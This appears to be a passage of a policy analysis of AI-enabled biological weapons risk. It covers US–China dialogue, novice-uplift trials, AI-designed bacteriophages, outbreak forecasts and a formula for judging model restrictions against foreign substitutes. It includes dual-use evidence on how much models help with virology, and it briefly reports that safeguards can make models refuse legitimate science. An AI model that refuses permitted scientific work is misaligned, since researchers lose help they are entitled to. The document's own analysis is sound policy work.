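Another objection is that a race rewards speed over care. It goes back at least to *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The think tank warned that heavy investment by companies and nations hoping to profit from AI in biotechnology could be creating competition that puts speed before safety. It considered this risk particularly acute in relation to China, where other features of the biotechnology sector also make damaging accidents more likely.

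CNAS described a possibility. Rivalry's effect on behavior inside laboratories is hard to measure, but its influence on political leaders is easier to see. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), President Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add new AI guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He was talking about AI in general, but any rule on biological models would face the same objection.

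People who favor the race can use CNAS's point about China to support their own position. If Chinese laboratories have more accidents, slowing American ones may only move risky work to a less careful place. The strength of this argument depends on whether the work would move and how long the rule would delay it. A country could lose its lead by banning a whole line of research. A three-week safety test would hardly matter to a country with a two-year lead, though it might matter a great deal to a company one month ahead of its competitor.

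Rules that bind every company can reduce the competitive pressure to cut corners, at least within one country. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* takes roughly this approach, calling for both preserving the American lead and making safeguards binding. It finds that safeguards on the most advanced AI models are mostly voluntary and therefore vulnerable to competitive pressure. It recommends licensed private auditors to enforce safety outcomes that the government defines, mandatory screening of DNA orders from private customers, and federal licenses for sensitive laboratory equipment.

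Mandatory audits keep an American company from losing ground to a domestic competitor that skips them, but it may still lose ground to a Chinese one. The Belfer Center leaves that problem for later, when the United States would extend its framework abroad through treaties and shared technical standards. It also warns that the country cannot "sacrifice technological advantage in the name of caution," but doesn't explain what should happen if a necessary safeguard reduced that advantage. Its proposals are still aimed at catastrophic misuse by anyone, and the wish for a lead affects how burdensome the safeguards may be but has little influence on what they are meant to prevent.

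The order of steps makes sense because a rival's restraint may depend on one's own. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology-policy analyst Paul Triolo explains that before the two governments can warn each other of serious AI incidents, each needs a domestic system that makes its own companies report them, since otherwise it has nothing to pass on.

Tone may also matter, because when an American commission announces that it wants to slow China down, Chinese officials have some reason to suspect that an American safety proposal serves the same purpose. But restraint by one side will not automatically be copied. The Belfer Center is right that the United States cannot count on rivals to accept the same ethical limits, which is an argument for finding limits that rivals would want anyway.

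### What the United States and China have reason to agree on

Neither the United States nor China gains anything if a terrorist group starts a pandemic. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, argued on similar grounds that the two countries should work together to keep AI models from helping bad actors acquire biological or chemical weapons. They wanted the governments to reach a common understanding of the risks and possible countermeasures first, and negotiate specific outcomes later.

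They could point to some groundwork. The Brookings Institution in Washington and a center at Tsinghua University in Beijing have held unofficial talks on AI and national security since 2019, which helped prepare a meeting between the US and Chinese governments in Geneva in May 2024. In 2026 Brookings also published a report on a common understanding of AI risks from non-state groups.

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the US and Chinese presidents agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. TAG24 reports that, before the meeting, analysts had named AI-designed biological weapons among the leaders' mutual concerns. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol, in particular to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

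In late September, the U.S. and Chinese governments formally announced the dialogue and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions, which match closely except for the name. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue," and the Chinese government calls it the "AI Dialogue." The two governments agreed to it during tensions over AI, as the headline of Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, indicates.

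The next exchange was due in November. On November 10, according to The Straits Times, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. If those methods included biological tests, sharing them would be close to what the illustrative table recommends, since each country is safer when the other tests well.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, days after the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology. They pledged more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account summarized in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, but announced no major breakthrough. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump spoke against global regulation of AI while Xi called for the two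 countries to coordinate on safety. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

So far this is weak evidence of cooperation on biology. The September announcements address the risks and benefits of AI in general and do not mention biological weapons. The triggers that experts suggested to VOA for the incident channel were mostly digital, such as an AI agent breaking into computer systems or an accidental cyberattack shutting down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official also cited by VOA, thought the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship allows. In his view, China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can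 catch up, which complicates any talks.

Even US officials who care only about advantage have a reason to continue safety talks with China. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports former officials' view that these talks give the American government insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. They may be right, although Chinese officials could read the article and decide to reveal less.

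The usual objection to agreements on biological weapons is that nobody can verify them. The same equipment can make vaccines and weapons, and a state can hide a weapons program inside ordinary laboratories. The standard example is the Soviet Union, which joined the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, but secretly ran an enormous weapons program. The treaty has no inspection system that could have exposed it.

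The Soviet case is strong evidence against relying on a rival's promise to give up something it secretly wants. It has less bearing on measures a government wants for its own protection. China, for example, can benefit from keeping its own models from helping terrorists even if it does not trust the United States.

Some of these measures are also easy to check. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, which found that it refuses requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models do. Anyone can download such a model and repeat the test, so the two governments could agree on a standard for refusals and each could check whether the other's developers meet it. Governments can't check for secret weapons laboratories this way, so they have to rely on intelligence and good countermeasures. The commission's case for a strong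 biotechnology sector is most convincing as a response to this threat.

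## Judging how much AI adds to the risk

A refusal test on Kimi K2.5 shows whether the model will answer a dangerous request, but not whether the answer would bring anyone closer to a weapon. A government that wants to prevent pandemics needs to know both, because rules on AI models can remove only the risk that AI adds. If someone could do the same harm with textbooks and a search engine, restricting models would slow research without protecting anyone. A government that wants a lead over its rivals also needs to estimate this added risk, so that it can tell what slowing its own companies would achieve.

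AI could raise the risk by letting more people do what trained virologists already do, which matters mainly because it adds to the number of possible attackers. It could also help experts do new things, such as design an agent unlike any in nature. Far fewer people would gain this new capability at first, but they already have laboratories and training, and existing vaccines might not work against what they made. A government needs separate studies to estimate the two effects, because a trial with beginners reveals little about how much a model helps an experienced team.

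### A laboratory trial with beginners

The best evidence on wider access comes from a randomized trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience and spent eight weeks in a real laboratory near Boston. The team randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters.

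The tasks stood in for the steps a scientist takes to rebuild a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the end product. Participants received goals but no instructions for reaching them. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6 percent), and a difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

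The trial is weaker evidence against uplift than those figures suggest, because so few people finished. The team had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the rates the team observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

Most of the other results favored the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of people with models succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the others, and they finished about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked, more people in the model group completed the step. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Models could therefore have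 slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. The team added this analysis afterward because completion rates were low, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

The completion rates also do not measure how many beginners could make a virus on their own. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, whereas an attacker would have to obtain everything and join the steps together. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks.

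A later study, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), traced some of the failures to bad advice. The study, conducted on behalf of the nonprofit SecureBio and the research organization RAND, used chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to reexamine a planning step in the DNA task that people could complete entirely on a computer. The notebooks showed that only 29 people in the model group had used a workable plan in their last attempt, although the original analysis had credited 56 with choosing the right materials. Twelve people succeeded, which is 41 percent of the 29 but only about 21 percent of the 56. The lower rate had suggested that the problem was poor laboratory technique rather than bad plans.

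If all 60 people who requested materials had worked from a correct plan and succeeded at the same 41 percent rate, about 25 would have finished the task. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who found the right plan were likely more able. The 41 percent also doesn't measure uplift, which would require the same figure for people without models. But it does weaken the claim that the trial revealed a barrier purely of hands-on skill. Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so a new trial might find a larger effect.

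As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a trial. In an account published by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, one of the people who ran the Active Site trial notes that companies released four new leading models during the trial.

### Why beginners did better at a computer

In the same month as the Active Site results, a study of computer-based ("in silico") biology tasks had very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners difficult biology questions and design problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. With language models, they were about four times as accurate as with the internet alone. On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, beginners with models beat experts who had only the internet.

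| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 beginners | 57 beginners, 10 without and 47 with a science or technical background |
| Models | Leading models of mid-2025 | Largely the same generation |
| Measure | Completed laboratory work | Correct answers |
| Result | 5.2 percent finished with models, 6.6 percent without | 4.16 times as accurate with models (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
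| Main weakness | Too few successes to detect a moderate effect | Small groups, and a few people found some test questions online |

Since the models were much the same, their quality explains little of the gap. Much of it probably comes from the number of things that have to go right in a laboratory. If a procedure has five steps and a beginner has an even chance at each, the whole procedure works about 3 percent of the time. A model that made two of the steps certain to succeed would raise this to 12.5 percent, so a beginner could get much better answers to many questions and still usually fail. If one hands-on step succeeded only 10 percent of the time, the whole procedure would succeed at most 10 percent of the time, however good the advice on the other steps.

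Beginners also struggle to tell good advice from bad. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong." An experienced biologist might notice the errors. A wrong answer that loses one mark on a written test can waste a week in a laboratory.

People also got less out of the models than the models could provide. Hindustan Times reports that on a test of virology troubleshooting, experts averaged 22 percent, beginners with models 28 percent, and the latest models working alone 55 to 61 percent. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because watching someone perform a technique makes it easier to copy. Practice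 may help people get more out of chatbots, though people who used the models more in the trial were no better at growing cells.

Newer tests are designed to resemble daily laboratory work more closely. Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench-Protocol*, collected 149 changes that scientists had made to published procedures during real experiments, and asked nine models to work out the same changes. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2 percent, and the others scored between 34.1 and 47.1 percent. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test in which models interpret raw data from 100 routine tasks. The test uses raw data because charts chosen for scientific papers tend to be cleaner than the failed experiments and ambiguous images that scientists deal with. Both tests can detect bad advice of the kind that misled participants in 2025, but they take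 place on a computer, so they cannot measure what a person would do with the advice.

### Can AI design a new virus?

The National Academies committee concluded in 2025 that available AI tools could design single molecules, including toxins, but that none could design a new virus from scratch. The data needed to train such a tool did not exist either. A shortage of data on viral function, such as measurements of transmissibility, also limited tools that suggest changes to known viruses.

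Researchers at Stanford University and the nonprofit Arc Institute have since produced a partial exception. In August 2026, *Science* published their work on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The team used two models called Evo, which predict genetic sequences much as a language model predicts text (Ozkan, 2026, *Scientists use AI to design new viruses for the first time*).

The researchers began with one of the best-studied viruses in biology, which has 11 genes and infects only the bacterium *E. coli*. Tom's Hardware's *AI creates 16 new viruses that never existed in nature* describes how they gave the model extra training on this virus and about 15,000 of its closest relatives. The model proposed about 700,000 genomes. The researchers selected and built 285 of these, and 16 worked.

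This is a real advance because the model wrote complete genomes that functioned in living cells. According to Xataka's *La IA ha creado un virus que la naturaleza no había creado*, each of the 16 phages differed from its nearest natural relative by 67 to 392 mutations, and 13 contained mutations that the researchers could not find in any known natural sequence. Some outcompeted the original virus. Mixtures of the new phages also overcame three strains of bacteria that had become resistant to the original virus, although Tom's Hardware notes that the phages evolved during that experiment, so this result was partly due to natural selection.

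The novelty of the viruses is open to dispute. In December the pseudonymous blogger eukaryote, who has an academic background in bacteriophages, compared the method to tuning a language model on thousands of poems, many of them copies of the same one, and then prompting it with that poem's opening line (*Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, 2026). The model returns a variation on a poem it was trained on. Xataka likewise describes Evo as closer to an optimizer of evolution than a machine that creates life from nothing, and cites an analysis that rated concern about its ability to create new threats as low to moderate.

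The experiment also had advantages that work on a human virus would lack. The model had thousands of close relatives of the bacterial virus to learn from. Clear spots on a plate of bacteria showed within hours which designs worked, and the 269 failed designs hurt nobody. No test of whether a virus spreads between people is that quick or safe. Último Segundo's *IA cria vírus e cientistas alertam para risco de armas biológicas* (2026) also reports that the team had removed viruses of humans, animals, plants and fungi from the training data, so the result is weak evidence of how well the models would handle them.

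The committee's conclusion therefore still fits the published evidence on human viruses, but it is too strong for viruses in general. Claims in the other direction also need qualifying. According to a Homeland Security Newswire summary of a discussion by the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, AI "can already design novel biological threats." That is defensible for toxins, since redesigned toxins got past screening software in 2025, but no published experiment supports it for a virus that could cause a pandemic.

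eukaryote argues that the technology behind the phages has not yet produced truly new viruses, but still wants researchers to stop before it does. Último Segundo reports that Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security raised the risks of laboratory leaks and weapons in a commentary in the same issue of *Science*.

### Where experts disagree

Some experts think AI gives little help to people who lack laboratory skill. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a deadly agent takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping it works. It also takes the ability to work out why a delicate experiment failed, which textbooks alone do not teach. Lentzos and colleagues made a similar argument from the history of weapons programs.

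The low completion rates support them, and laboratory work was even harder for beginners than specialists had expected. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the Active Site results. The median forecast was that 12 percent would finish without models and 27 percent with them. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30 percent without models and 40 percent with them. But one result is evidence against their view. More than half of the people without models grew cells, a task that experts had thought would depend heavily on personal instruction.

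People who hold this view could change their minds if the trial were repeated with current models and beginners with models finished much more often than beginners without them. METR gives a gap of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would matter for policy. Better scores on written tests should persuade them much less, because the generation of models that did well on such tests in 2025 did not help more beginners complete the laboratory work.

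Another view is that AI already helps people with moderate skill, such as someone with a year or two of laboratory experience. They can handle the equipment, ask better questions and recognize at least some wrong answers. Hong and colleagues suggest a similar reason why their results differ from reports of AI speeding up trained researchers' work. If they are right, a trial with beginners underestimates the uplift for the people who most need watching.

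This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial with people at that level. METR warns that trials with experts will be substantially harder to run, since experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define. A trial with moderately skilled people working with a harmless virus would be easier. If participants with AI models completed no more work than those without them, the case for this view would be much weaker. If they completed the same work in half the time, the result would still matter, but less than if they completed work they couldn't do before.

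A third group expects a sharp change, and the June letter from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic reflects a similar worry. Such a change could happen because a long procedure succeeds only if every step does. In the five-step example, raising the chance of success at each step from 50 to 80 percent raises the chance of finishing from 3 to 33 percent. Steadily improving models could therefore appear useless for years and then become useful within one or two model generations.

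Whether that happens depends on what caused the failures in the Active Site trial. If bad advice caused most of them, better models should prevent most of them. If one or two hands-on steps were to blame, completion rates will stay low no matter how good the advice becomes. The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues, the best available evidence on this question, points somewhat toward bad advice, though only for one task. If two or three further trials found completion rates stuck near 5 percent while the models' advice became reliable, that would be a reason to doubt that a sharp change is coming. A sign of new capability would be designs that begin to work despite being very different from any known virus.

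The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed do not expect a sharp change. After learning the results, they gave a median prediction that 7 percent of beginners with AI models would finish if the study were repeated in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. But their earlier forecast had been too high, and Parry and colleagues note that scores on AI benchmarks have tended to rise faster than forecasters expected.

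Together, the studies suggest that mid-2025 models helped beginners modestly, and there is good reason to think 2026 models help them more. The studies leave the effect on skilled people largely unmeasured.

### Acting on a wide range of estimates

Parry and colleagues also asked how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent. A quarter of the respondents said 0.005 percent or less and another quarter said 1 percent or more, so even the middle half of the answers covered a 200-fold range.

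The trial narrowed that range and lowered the median to 0.2 percent. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. They also said how various results from a repeat with newer models would affect their views.

| Hypothetical share completing the core tasks with models | Median forecast of a large human-caused outbreak |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.3 percent |
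| 25 percent | 0.7 percent |
| 50 percent | 1.3 percent |

These figures lie close to a straight line:

Outbreak risk (percent) ≈ 0.2 + 0.02 × (percent of beginners who finish)

At a completion rate of 5 percent, beginners account for only 0.1 percentage points of the 0.3 percent risk. The other 0.2 presumably reflects accidents, states and people who already have the skills. The formula only summarizes median opinions, but it explains why the forecasters thought that five times as many successful beginners would roughly double the risk. A rule aimed only at beginners could do little to reduce the larger part of the risk as these forecasters saw it.

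Estimates of how much AI adds to the risk may take years to converge. It is more practical for officials to ask what harm would result from adopting each measure too early or too late, since this differs between measures.

Acting too early mainly harms research. METR notes that safeguards can make models refuse legitimate scientific questions, which becomes a bigger loss as the models become more useful to scientists. Broad bans can also block new treatments. In November, *AI medicine breakthrough* (Words, 2026) reported that scientists said they had used AI-designed bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, to treat a person with a life-threatening infection. One patient is not enough to show that the treatment works, but nobody could have tried it if governments had responded to the alarming headlines in August by banning all AI-designed viruses.

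The harm from acting too late depends heavily on whether anyone can undo the decision. Suppose new models raise the yearly chance of a large outbreak from 0.3 to 0.7 percent, and nobody notices until a trial six months later. The delay adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of an outbreak. A developer that controls access to the models can then tighten the safeguards. But if it has released them as open-weight models, it can't take them back, and over five years the added chance would be about 2 percentage points, ten times as much, unless other defenses improved. A developer with the same uncertain evidence can therefore be justified in releasing a model through its own service and still have reason not to publish the model's parameters.

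METR's main proposal, which builds on this difference, is to run laboratory trials about every six months and use them to check the faster written tests that companies apply to each new model. It limits the proposal to releases that companies can largely reverse, and to periods when the risk between trials is tolerable. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is little for a government, and most of that cost is fixed, so adding another model is cheap. Staff are scarcer than money, since four people had to work on the trial full time for more than a year. A government that wants results in 2028 should probably start hiring well before then.

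Safeguards also take months to build. METR therefore advises companies to develop and test them before a trial shows that they are necessary, and to think in advance about which results would trigger their use. Preparing a safeguard hinders research far less than applying it to everyone, so even an official who doubts that AI adds much to the risk can support the preparation. Such an official can also support defenses that would help against any outbreak, whatever its cause.

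Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is supposed to speed up research on medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. In the same article, Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's center on AI and security, concedes that nobody knows exactly how fast the technology will advance or who will first try to misuse it. He argues for building the preventive infrastructure now.

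## What competitive analysis can contribute

The Active Site trial compared people who had AI models with people who had only the internet. An official considering restricting one model needs instead to compare that model with whatever its users would try next. Many alternatives come from other countries, so even an official who cares only about preventing pandemics has to study foreign developers and governments.

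### The method and its uses

Competitive analysis, the systematic comparison of rivals, is related to an older practice called net assessment, which compares two sides' strengths, weaknesses and strategies over the long run. The Pentagon set up an office for net assessment in 1973. American planners could learn little from a count of Soviet tanks, for example, until they also counted the weapons that would face those tanks and asked how each army meant to fight. Net assessments often look decades ahead and diagnose the situation without recommending what to do. An analysis for an oversight office can be much narrower, covering one rule for the few years it would be in force.

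For example, if a government were considering managed access for a domestic company's biological AI model, the analyst would work through five steps.

1. State the decision that the analysis serves. "Who is winning in biotechnology?" leads nowhere in particular. "Should users of this model have to prove their identity for the next three years?" tells the analyst which foreign tools matter.
2. Choose measures that could change the decision. Here they are whether foreign models can do the same task and who can get hold of them. A rival's total research budget could double without affecting the answer.
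3. Compare like with like. The models should face the same task with similar computing power, and a model that a foreign company has merely announced shouldn't count as one that people can download.
4. Estimate responses. Foreign developers may copy the restriction, ignore it or court the customers it turns away.
5. State how confident the estimate is and what evidence would change it.

An oversight office can use competitive analysis to find out whether a restricted tool has a substitute abroad, what its own country loses through restraint, whether a state might seek biological weapons, and where foreign rules leave gaps or match domestic ones. The question about substitutes comes up most often and is the easiest to quantify.

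### How a substitute weakens a restriction

Suppose misuse of an AI tool adds 1,000 expected deaths a year, and a restriction prevents all of them as long as the misusers have no substitute. After one year, a foreign developer releases a similar tool, and 90 percent of the misusers can switch to it. The restriction then prevents 100 deaths a year, because it stops only the 10 percent who can't switch. Over three years, it prevents 1,000 + 100 + 100 = 1,200 deaths, compared with 3,000 if no substitute had appeared.

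The general formula is:

Deaths prevented = H × [D + (1 − s) × (T − D)]

H is the number of expected deaths that the tool adds each year, T is the length of the restriction in years, D is the delay before a substitute appears, and s is the share of misusers who can switch. The formula holds when the substitute arrives before the restriction ends. With H at 1,000 and T at three years, it gives these results:

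| When the substitute appears | 50 percent can switch | 90 percent can switch | 99 percent can switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already available | 1,500 | 300 | 30 |
| After 1 year | 2,000 | 1,200 | 1,020 |
| After 2 years | 2,500 | 2,100 | 2,010 |
| Not within 3 years | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

If a substitute is already available, the effect of oversight depends almost entirely on what share of misusers can switch to it. That share matters much less if the substitute is two years away, so an analyst with limited time should focus on estimating the delay.

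Competitive analysis can supply the delay before a foreign substitute arrives and the switching share. In the original example, these two figures make three years of restriction equivalent to 1.2 years of complete protection. But studying foreign developers can't show how many expected deaths the tool adds each year. If it added one instead of 1,000, the substitute would still arrive on the same date, and the restriction would prevent about one death in three years. The estimate of 1,000 has to come from research on uplift and on the hazard itself.

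The analysis also doesn't settle how much the deaths should count. If 4 percent of the victims would be American, as assumed earlier, an official who counts only American lives would count 48 of the 1,200 deaths, while another official might count all of them. The two could therefore disagree about the rule even if they agreed on every fact about the foreign tool.

Whether the restriction is worthwhile also changes over time once losses at home are counted. If it delays medicines that would have saved 300 people a year, it saves a net 700 lives in the first year. Once the substitute is out, the restriction causes a net loss of 200 lives a year, so keeping it for three years saves 300 lives in total, while ending it after one year saves 700. The later losses would be smaller if medical researchers could also switch to the foreign tool. Even so, the restriction should have a review date when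 a substitute is on the way.

How others respond to a restriction can matter more than anything else in the formula. If the restriction creates so much demand abroad that the substitute arrives in six months, it prevents 750 deaths instead of 1,200. If the foreign developer adopts the same restriction and nobody else steps in, the two restrictions together prevent 3,000. Persuading that developer to adopt it would prevent another 1,800 deaths, more than the first restriction prevents on its own.

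### Looking for substitutes among biological tools

The most systematic inventory of biological AI models is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. According to *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), the team searched eight categories of tool, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the automation of experiments, and found 1,131 tools (the published count that Chan and colleagues cite is slightly lower). It chose 57 of the most advanced for closer assessment, rated each for maturity, availability and capabilities relevant to misuse, and combined the ratings into one score.

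RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 tools "Red," meaning high concern, and another 15 "Amber," meaning they should be followed up case by case. Several of the Red tools can predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity. Eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5 percent) are fully open source, but with so few tools, reclassifying the open-source status of one would change that share by almost eight percentage points.

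Availability also went into the score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the top tier as tools with high misuse potential "due to dangerous capabilities and accessibility." A tool can therefore be placed in that tier partly because anyone can download it, so the tier's large share of open tools may partly reflect the scoring. Chan and colleagues report a result that is more useful for judging substitutes, which is that in the index, a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities did not correlate with its accessibility. Some developers withhold tools, as Google DeepMind does with AlphaProteo, but overall the more dangerous tools have been no harder to get than the others.

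The 57 tools came from 24 countries. Zakaria adds that many such tools need only modest computing power and open data, so export controls on advanced chips may not stop anyone from building them. This suggests that substitutes for biological tools will often appear quickly, and that an agreement between the United States and China would not cover many developers.

Counts of the tools each country produces don't show that any particular tool has a foreign equivalent. A model that predicts how immune systems respond can't replace one that designs proteins, however many countries produce both. To find equivalents, an official would have to match tools by function. The published index doesn't allow this because, as Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, it doesn't name the finalists. There is good reason to withhold a list of the most worrying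 tools, but doing so means outsiders can't check the ratings.

The index also goes out of date quickly. Most of the finalists were less than 18 months old when the team did its research. RAND is building a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, which it plans to update continuously, with public summaries and more detailed assessments for trusted governments.

A substitute can be domestic, and it can come from a general-purpose AI model rather than a biological one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from an industry body for AI developers, lists helping to create new tools among the capabilities that deserve attention. If a general-purpose agent can write a passable version of a restricted design program, the delay gained by restricting it depends on progress in general-purpose models at home and abroad.

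### Testing foreign general-purpose models

The US government tests Chinese general-purpose models through CAISI. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* summarizes one early round, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better in nearly every category, and solved over 20 percent more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity.

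In May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the leading American models. Its method, which resembles the scoring of school exams, assigns each model an ability and each question a difficulty, and the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between them. CAISI gave equal weight to five fields, estimated every model's ability and looked up when American models had reached DeepSeek's level.

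Eight months looks like exactly the delay that the substitution formula needs. But it is an average, and the gap differed enormously between fields.

| Test | GPT-5.5 (US) | Claude Opus 4.6 (US) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity challenges | 71 percent | 46 percent | 32 percent |
| Software engineering, unpublished tasks | 78 percent | 60 percent | 44 percent |
| Research-level science | 79 percent | 72 percent | 74 percent |
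| Graduate-level science questions | 96 percent | 91 percent | 90 percent |

In science, DeepSeek's model was roughly level with Opus 4.6, which had come out about two months earlier. If the other figures in the illustrative example stay the same, three years of restriction prevent 900 deaths with a delay of eight months, but 450 with a delay of two months. An official who applied the headline eight-month figure to biology could expect twice the benefit that the restriction would deliver.

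Even the science scores are only a rough guide, since they cover physics and chemistry as well as biology and involve no hazardous work. Neither CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro nor its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, gives a result for hazardous biology. The Kimi evaluation covered cybersecurity, software engineering, scientific knowledge, mathematics and how closely the model's answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. CAISI may well test for dangerous biological help in private, and it would be unwise to publish the details. It could still publish the estimated delay, which people outside the government need in order to judge a restriction.

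For now, evidence on biology has to come from elsewhere. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) is a Chinese edition of a CNAS report on China's advanced AI. According to its summary, DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6 percent on a test of virology skills, compared with a human average of 22.6 percent. People can download that model, so managed access to an American model of similar ability would do little to stop a determined misuser. The safeguards on open-weight models don't change this much. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) tested how often 52 models refuse risky biological questions, and the open-weight models, both American and Chinese, all fell in the lower half of the range. Refusal tests like this one do not measure uplift.

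CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of a major model's release. That is enough time for written questions and refusal tests, but for anything about laboratory work, the assessors would have to rely on regular trials of the kind METR proposes.

The estimates also go out of date. By autumn, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, put the lag of another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, at around four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. That article is about cybersecurity, so the four-month figure, like the eight-month one, may not apply well to biology.

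Who runs the comparison also matters. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the early DeepSeek results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI," according to MeriTalk's *CAISI report finds American AI dominates, DeepSeek lags*. His department promotes American industry, so it has an interest in results that help sell American models, while DeepSeek has the opposite interest. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, its V4 model was about level with two-month-old American models, so the choice of tests alone accounts for about six months of the estimated gap.

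CAISI's version is probably the better guide to overall ability. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and included private tests, which developers can't train for. It also published findings awkward for American companies, including that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. These practices make a comparison more believable, but they don't ensure that it covers the right subject, because even careful analysts at an agency worried about commercial leadership will tend to measure coding before virology.

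### What restraint costs at home

A restriction does more harm if the work it hinders will move abroad. To estimate that harm, an official needs to know how strong foreign competitors are and how easily researchers, companies and money can move. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), whose case for a national lead came up earlier, has collected a lot of evidence on these questions.

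NSCEB's staff paper *The Future of U.S.–China Biotechnology Competition* (December 2025) focuses on drugs. It reports that registries listed more than 7,100 clinical trials in China in 2024 and about 6,000 in the United States. It attributes part of the growth in Chinese trials to a 2018 reform that lets a company begin a trial if the regulator does not object within a set time. Chinese companies are also licensing more of their discoveries to other companies, which pay for the right to develop or sell them. Chinese companies were the sellers in 5 percent of licensing deals worth at least $50 million upfront in 2022, and in 42 percent in the first quarter of 2025.

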